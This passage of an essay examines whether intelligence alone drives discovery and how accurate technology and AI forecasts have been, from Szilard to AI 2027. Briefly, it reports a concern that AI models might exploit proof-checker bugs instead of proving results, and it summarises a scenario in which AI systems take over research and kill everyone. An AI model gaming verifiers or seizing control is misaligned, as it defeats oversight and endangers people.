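The rule doesn't specify how many observations a mind needs. Nielsen wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone, because even their possibility would have seemed implausible without many more experiments. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that the Sun was evidence enough to take very large explosions seriously, since nobody could explain what powered it. Estimates of how long the Sun could last support him. A Sun made of burning coal would last about 5,000 years, and one heated by its own gravitational shrinking would last tens of millions. Anyone who knew that the Earth was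 older than that could infer an unknown source of energy. But geologists had to learn the Earth's age from rocks, and nobody could tell from sunlight that uranium can split. Nielsen accepts that a very smart mind can sometimes deduce a surprising amount from little evidence.

### Getting the answer out of a theory

Public-key cryptography is Nielsen's example of a discovery that needed only thought. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages generally had to agree on a key in private first. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed in 1976 that two strangers can agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send.

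Suppose Ann and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Ann secretly picks 6, calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends Ann 19. Ann then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and each takes the remainder after dividing by 23:

$$19^6 \equiv 8^{15} \equiv 5^{90} \equiv 2 \pmod{23}$$

Both now have the number 2, which neither of them sent. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer to work out the shared number. Mathematicians had known this kind of arithmetic for well over a century, so somebody could have found the method much earlier. Nielsen regards the method as a new phenomenon that had been hidden in existing ideas about computation, not just as clever engineering.

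Water shows how hard it can be to deduce such things from a theory. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, governs the particles in a water molecule, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe how water flows. Physicists have spent some twenty years studying water from first principles, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had deduced the Navier–Stokes equations from the Schrödinger equation.

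Brute force fails because even one molecule takes too many numbers to describe. A water molecule has ten electrons, and each needs three coordinates, so a description that allows only ten values for each coordinate already takes 10³⁰ numbers. To derive waves and whirlpools from the physics of molecules, a physicist has to find an approximation that discards nearly all of this detail and keeps the part that matters. Nielsen expects that many useful phenomena are hidden in theories people already have, and that a superintelligence would eventually find many of them. He considers this a qualitatively new kind of power.

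He also thinks AlphaFold comes close to doing this already. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, rather than deducing the shapes from physics, and it succeeded where physical simulations had mostly failed. So an accurate theory isn't always enough, because a mind also has to be able to calculate with it. When the calculation is too hard, measurements may be the faster way to an answer that the theory determines in principle.

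### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence, as an economist might, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon. For comparison, the marginal return to pilots is low in an air force that has run out of planes, because hiring more pilots would help little. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the return to intelligence being high.

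He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks five things would still limit it. First, cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are too chaotic or complicated for anyone to predict much better than people do now. Fourth, laws, habits and governments obstruct it. Fifth, it can't break the laws of physics.

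Only the laws of physics are permanent on this list. Amodei argues that, given time, a very capable system would find ways around many of the other limits, for example by inventing a method to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He therefore expects these limits to slow intelligence severely at first and less over time.

In biology, Amodei expects AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Much of the field's progress, he says, comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, often with little money and often years after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.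 Amodei takes this as a sign that biology is limited more by a lack of ingenuity than by a lack of experiments.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from hindsight. People remember the neglected clue that led to CRISPR and forget the many that would have led nowhere. A researcher who makes one great discovery also tends to get a bigger laboratory, which makes the next discovery easier.

A little arithmetic shows how much the estimate demands. If waiting that nobody can shorten makes up a fraction *w* of the time a project takes today, then even instant thinking can't speed it up by more than

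$$\text{maximum speedup} = \frac{1}{w}$$

A tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most 10% of the original time, and a hundredfold speedup only if it takes up at most 1%. Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get from start to finish in about a year, roughly a tenth of the usual time. He is very skeptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first try.

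### The charge of thinkism

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, introduced the word "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He thinks people who expect a superintelligence to transform science overnight hold this belief. He argues that nobody, however fast they think, can discover how cells age from existing data alone. Someone has to run the experiments, and living things take time to grow old. Porcino, in *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, takes the argument to mean that a very smart AI can't take over the world just by thinking. Long Now, a foundation Kelly helped to start, reports that he has since gone further and now calls the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth.

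The disagreement is mostly about how many experiments a better mind would need. Kelly's argument works against anyone who thinks experiments are unnecessary, but few people now defend that view. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that good prediction often requires experiments, and Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out. A perfect mind that ran out of niobium for a physics experiment would look for another supplier, another metal or an experiment that needs neither, though other skeptics picture it unable to make any progress in physics until the next shipment arrives.

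It could be far fewer. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Someone who tests one compound at a time may need almost 20 years. A better experimenter numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023, writes each number in binary as ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the next every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten at once. If only the third and tenth mixtures kill the bacterium, the right compound is the one whose number has a 1 in exactly those two places. She has her answer in a week. (A rich laboratory could get it just as fast by running 1,024 tests side by side, so here intelligence replaces money.)

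But she can't do it in less than a week, and she can't do it with nine mixtures if she knows nothing about the compounds beforehand. Nine yes-or-no results can form only 512 patterns, too few to tell 1,024 compounds apart. Real compounds also interfere with each other, and several or none of them might work.

Better ideas can also make each experiment easier. Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge number of patients to tell whether they do anything. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is about

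$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients (their standard deviation). A drug with an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while one with an effect of 0.5 needs only 64. So a mind that could invent much stronger drugs would spend much less time testing whether they work. Safety is another matter. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, a group of 64 has only about a 6% chance of including anyone who gets it.

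### What the AI results of 2026 needed

In 2026 AI systems made major discoveries in mathematics, where Nielsen's rule says that thinking should be enough.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given number is always close to the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Computers had checked over ten trillion zeros and found no exception, but checking cases can't prove a statement about infinitely many of them.

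On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove a related statement in another part of number theory.

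The proof required no new observation of the physical world, but a number theorist cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also notes that Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months, whereas most of the several hundred results OpenAI released in October took a single prompt each.

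It also required a reliable way to catch mistakes. Written out, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that one program wasn't enough because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had just finished a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

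Even when a discovery takes only thought, it can be very hard to tell how near it is. Claude had worked on the zeta function before. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one copy of Claude working for three and a half hours one night in August, without using the network. Another copy had given it an idea to develop. It found that the idea did not work, then turned the same mathematical object around and used it to reach a new result about the zeros. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier, but it was solved three months later.

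AI also contributed to work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. The programmer Simon Willison writes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on it with AI tools for almost a year before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI announced its own solution in September. It showed that a fluid obeying these equations can, under a perfectly smooth push, reach a point in finite time where the equations break down. Real water consists of molecules and never flows infinitely fast, so the proof applies only to the equations, and physicists still need experiments to find out where water stops obeying them.

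Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this kind of ability may not extend much beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. If he is right, how long a test takes matters a great deal. An AI system working in Lean can try a step, see it fail and try another thousands of times a day, while a biologist waiting for mice to age gets an answer every two or three years.

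### Where new technologies fall

Theory is often enough to determine whether a technology is possible at all. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated from basic physics that a simple solar cell can turn at most about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Engineers have been approaching that limit ever since, and nobody has had to build a cell to find out whether the same design could reach 60%. But their calculation did not cover what a solar panel would cost, which depended on factories, suppliers, subsidies and thousands of small improvements in manufacturing. The fall in prices over the 2010s surprised many people who knew the physics well, including Nielsen.

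Theory can also correctly predict that a device will work but be badly wrong about how well. In 1954, American physicists were sure that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would explode. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. Nielsen notes that they had overlooked a crucial reaction. One kind of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed was almost inert, added to the explosion. The reaction followed the physics they were already using, but nobody had made the right measurement.

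Reliability is harder still, because it depends on everything that can go wrong. If an engineer can't rule out unknown causes of failure by theory, she has to run the device and count its failures. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, she needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A smarter engineer would design a better device and might think of more causes to rule out, but she would still need the 3,000 trials to test for the causes she hasn't thought of.

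Theory helps least in predicting whether people will use the device. Amodei gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of technologies that work but have had much less effect than they could have, which he blames on regulation and misplaced fears. He thinks medicine is an exception, because doctors generally use drugs once regulators approve them. Both claims are based on observing what people did with earlier inventions.

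## How well people have forecast new technology

Rutherford had good reasons for dismissing atomic power in September 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more energy than the proton carried. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, so only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. The experiment therefore used more than ten million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford rightly called this a very poor way to produce power, but he also said, according to *The Times*, that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was "talking moonshine".

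Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read that report in London. He later said he was waiting at a traffic light when he saw a way around the problem. Nuclei don't repel neutrons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would become four and then eight, and the reaction would continue without anyone firing more particles at the element. After 80 doublings it would reach about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

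Rutherford and Szilard both reasoned from mechanism, using much the same published physics. Rutherford had shown that one method wouldn't work and concluded that none would. Szilard was right about what was possible, but he didn't know which element to use. He applied for a patent in 1934 and had some hope for beryllium, partly because the published atomic masses were wrong. Later he tried indium, which didn't work either. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to say there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. Only a few days earlier, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found the decisive evidence that uranium splits. Szilard heard about it in January and withdrew his letter.

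### Two forecasts from mechanism

By early 1940 physicists knew about fission, but most thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked what would happen if somebody separated out the rare isotope uranium-235. Fission releases neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape only through its surface, so the chain reaction grows if the lump is above a critical size. To calculate that size, Frisch and Peierls had to guess how readily a fast neutron splits uranium-235, because nobody had measured it.

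In a memorandum that March, they put the critical mass at about 600 grams, but the true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. The error was so large because mass grows with the cube of the radius, and their critical radius was about a quarter of the true one. They were still right about their main point, that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. They expected a 5-kilogram bomb to explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

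The memorandum gave no date for the first bomb, but it discussed the weapon's effects on people and governments. Frisch and Peierls predicted that wind would spread the radioactive material, that no shelter would protect a large population, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one in return. They also thought that the number of civilians it would kill might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. Fallout and nuclear deterrence both became part of the Cold War, but concern about civilian deaths didn't stop Britain from joining the project. These predictions about society were unusually accurate, perhaps because Frisch and Peierls were asking how a few governments would react to a weapon whose effects they could already describe.

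The engineer K. Eric Drexler also reasoned from mechanism when he forecast molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he predicted "assemblers", programmable machines that would build things by putting reactive molecules in place one at a time. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they follow genetic instructions to build proteins. In *Nanosystems* (1992) Drexler calculated how fast and how accurately such machines might work. In 1995 he told *Wired* that the first assembler would arrive in 2015, but nobody has built one yet.

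The chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible because the "fingers" holding each atom would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that enzymes work without fingers and that his machines could too. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such a system would perform. Drexler was wrong about timing, but whether assemblers are possible is still unsettled, and nobody has been able to test his predictions about society. His supporters can say that governments spent their nanotechnology budgets on materials science instead of on his program. That may well be true, but predicting when a technology will arrive includes predicting what people will pay for.

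Frisch and Peierls started from a reaction that experimenters had already seen and needed one missing number. Drexler started from ribosomes, and getting from those to an assembler required several machines that nobody knew how to build. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that a forecast from mechanism works when few steps are missing.

### Why famous forecasts prove little

People remember Szilard because he was right. If a forecaster makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Anyone who later reads only about a correct prediction will think the forecaster remarkable, and many people have made far more than 20 predictions.

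Famous failed forecasts have the same problem. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1903 *New York Times* article that put the first flying machine one to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. In 1901, a dejected Wilbur Wright had said that powered flight would take a thousand years. The story shows how badly even an inventor can judge timing, but it was chosen for that reason, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are.

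A fair test needs a list of forecasts that weren't chosen because they came true, and preferably graders who didn't write them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. It included two-way pocket phones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night. For Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), a panel judged the whole list and found that just under half of the innovations had arrived on time. The rate was about 80% in computing and communications and below half in other fields. If "very likely" means something like 85%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident on the list as a whole and about right on computers. Albright explains that the cost of computing had been falling steadily for years, so they could see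 roughly what would become affordable.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at hundreds of forecasts from many sources. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Of the nine features they examined, only the method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference. Shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But when Fye and colleagues ignored dates and asked only whether the event happened at all, forecasts based on consulting experts did best. So experts seem to be better at judging what is possible, and trends seem to be more useful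 for predicting when it will happen. Forecasters were about as likely to expect things too late as too early.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) studied forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Expert assessors rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, and found that those about gathering and processing information had done much better than those about weapons and other physical effects. Albright's panel and Fye and colleagues had found much the same difference, though Fye and colleagues couldn't explain it from their data. Steady trends in electronics are the most likely reason. If so, the good results are stronger evidence that computing is predictable than that people can forecast technology in general.

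### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether predictions made decades ahead are useful. He commissioned the research firm Arb to collect and grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Graders gave each prediction 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss and 2 for right, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). Asimov averaged 0.82 out of 2 on predictions made an average of 36 years ahead. Karnofsky thought Asimov had done well and Heinlein badly, and concluded in 2022 that the record of futurists was "fine".

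The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year. He reviewed the predictions of a longer list of well-known futurists and found that most of these forecasters were usually wrong. He also thought Karnofsky's graders had been too generous to vague or obvious predictions. According to Luu, the people who did better knew a particular field in detail, while those who did worst tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to everything.

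Estimates of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely with the grader. Kurzweil judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who graded them for Armstrong and colleagues rated a little over 40% true or nearly true, which the researchers thought surprisingly good. Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. These graders did not all use the same predictions or rules, so the figures are hard to compare, but they differ enough that any single hit rate calls for caution.

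A deeper problem with hit rates is that they depend on how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them itself. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Because the predictions have no stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether this is a good record on hard predictions or a poor record on easy ones. Arb's difficulty ratings were an attempt to fix this, but difficulty is a matter of judgment and is hard to judge once the outcome is known.

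### Extending a cost trend

Trend forecasts are easier to grade. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), the economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected past costs for 53 technologies, ranging from chemicals to computer hardware. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the past *m* years and extends it τ years into the future. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, then the variance of the forecast error is

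$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated trend. That error recurs every year, so the second term grows faster than the first and exceeds it when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 30 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. The model's central estimate for its cost in five years is 61% of today's, with about a two-in-three chance that it will be between 42% and 87%. For 20 years from now, the central estimate is 14% and the two-in-three range is 6% to 32%. It is still fairly safe to predict that the cost will fall over 20 years, but the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

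Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making the forecasts a person could have made at many past dates and comparing them with what followed. The errors grew with time much as the model predicts, but only after Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that last more than a year, which widen the errors. Few other forecasting methods come with such a realistic estimate of their likely error.

The model works only for technologies that already exist and have a price. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies whose costs had not been clearly improving, and a forecaster can't always know in advance which ones these will be. A cost forecast doesn't cover what people will do with the cheaper product.

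### The early record on AI, and the surveys

The leading researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, expected ten people to make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They were far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues think their proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, because these researchers knew the field best. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the 1960s, had less claim to expertise but turned out to be much closer to the truth.

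Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected predictions of when AI would reach human level. The dates did not converge over time, and they were spread so widely that most of them had to be wrong. That finding stands, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that a spreadsheet error had produced another of their findings, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

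Grace also ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 she asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median answers with what had happened by 2023 and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had even named 2023 as the year in which AI would write a good high school history essay. In 2022 Grace put the same questions to a new group, and nine milestones arrived earlier than the median answer and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

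Alexander suspects that many of those surveyed had no real model and gave a number of years that sounded reasonable. If a problem seemed hard but not hopeless, they would say six years, whether asked in 2016 or 2022. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question, which fits this explanation. When Grace asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when she asked about every occupation. The good result in 2016 may have been partly luck.

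It was also incomplete, because in 2023 nobody could grade the milestones that the researchers had put far in the future. They had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group had said 2037. AI systems did it in 2026. Both groups got the timing wrong, but by giving a date, the typical researcher had accepted that it was possible.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart. Survey respondents put the full automation of labor 69 years later, in 2116. Some of that gap may reflect the time businesses would need to adopt the machines, but Sarma and colleagues warn that answers depend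 heavily on definitions and wording. They also say that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check calibration.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence of that kind comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a proven record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved.

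Four of these concerned how well AI would do on tests of ability, which were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

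| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the outcomes aren't independent. All four came out the same way because AI in general improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

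Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. So people don't always underestimate new technology. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines need factories, customers and usually subsidies, and the experts' greater optimism about them made their forecasts less accurate.

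Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a group of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that this median beat the rule of no change, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

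The organizers had hoped to learn whose views about the far future to trust. They compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero for every kind of risk. This could be because forecasting a test score three years ahead and forecasting human extinction depend on different knowledge, or because 38 questions, most of them not about AI, were too few to reveal a real connection.

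### Still too slow

Forecasters had many chances to learn from these surprises, but they mostly kept underestimating AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

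Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had been the most cautious, AI experts somewhat less so, and the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic. Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd has some stake in the conclusion, since he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he includes his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

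Todd thinks one of his mistakes was misreading test scores. As AI systems improve steadily, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will predict progress that is much too slow. This is a mistake in extending a trend, and a forecaster can correct it without understanding how the systems work. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected it.

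One group of forecasts in his comparison did better. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. People were willing to pay for AI sooner than forecasters thought, though this spending has not yet led to faster economic growth.

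### Detailed scenarios

A tournament question covers one number or one event. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious forecast in "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay about the future of AI that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote down what he thought would happen in the coming year, took that as given, worked out the year after, and continued this way to 2026. The essay is a fair test of detailed reasoning when data are scarce.

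In 2025, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* graded 35 predictions from the essay's account of 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong. The share that were completely correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. On Arb's scale from 0 to 2, the average is between 1.3 and 1.4, compared with 0.82 for Asimov, though Asimov was looking about ten times as far ahead. The totals are rough because one person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. He had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than the ones about society.

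Kokotajlo went through the essay with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He explains that he had asked what the obvious next step would be for a program that could predict text. The first step was to make it a chatbot. After that, it could write notes to itself before answering, which researchers now call chain of thought, and then several copies could check and direct each other's work, as AI agents do today. He got the order right and was close on the dates, though he thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

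He was wrong about how companies would turn chatbots into agents. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. He expected many new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He was also far off on politics, predicting vast amounts of AI propaganda and a split internet, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology. Neither happened on anything like that scale.

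Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress overestimate how quickly the physical world changes. Kokotajlo answered that the chip factories were only one case. He said he had correctly predicted no self-driving cars and no jump in economic growth, and had guessed too low on chatbot users, expecting hundreds of millions when there turned out to be more than a billion. His defense is reasonable, and his mistakes about society went in both directions, which makes them harder to correct than a consistent bias.

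He and four co-authors used the same method again in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill everyone. At the time, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but thought it more likely than not that they would happen later.

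The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* story several times by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, a development that takes 18 months in the story would take 24. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI scores 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best real system scored 74.5%. The leading company in the story earns $18 billion a year, and OpenAI earned about $20 billion.

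The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. But it also dropped some of the older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from changing the list.

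Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become with the public, at least according to the survey they had chosen as a measure. They had also predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects into one national effort by the middle of 2026, but they found no sign of this. In December, MIT Technology Review made its own check and, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), found the predictions about coding, hacking, spending and electricity largely correct and those about society much weaker. For example, the stock market had not risen by 30%, and no crowd of 10,000 had marched against AI in Washington.

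Even a good forecaster will get much of a long story wrong. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Kokotajlo accepts this, but he writes scenarios because doing so exposes gaps in a plan or theory that are easy to miss in an abstract argument, and leads him to questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked.

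The graded part of *AI 2027* also contains few of its boldest claims. The authors admit that some of the early predictions were already true when they wrote them. The rest mostly extended trends in spending, computing power and coding ability. The dramatic part starts when AI systems do most AI research. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project said in November it expected an AI able to match the researchers at a leading company sometime in 2027. Kokotajlo says that the later story involves more technological transitions than his 2021 essay did and should be harder to predict.

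## Whether more capable forecasters are more accurate

The argument that greater intelligence leads to power assumes that greater intelligence improves predictions. Researchers have tested this assumption using questions about politics and economics, most of which resolve within months. They first tested people and, more recently, AI systems.

### What makes some people better forecasters

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock began collecting testable predictions, eventually about 28,000 from 284 experts, and waited to see which came true. Many were about whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The experts barely did better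 than that. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. They did best when looking one year ahead, and at three to five years they were close to chance.

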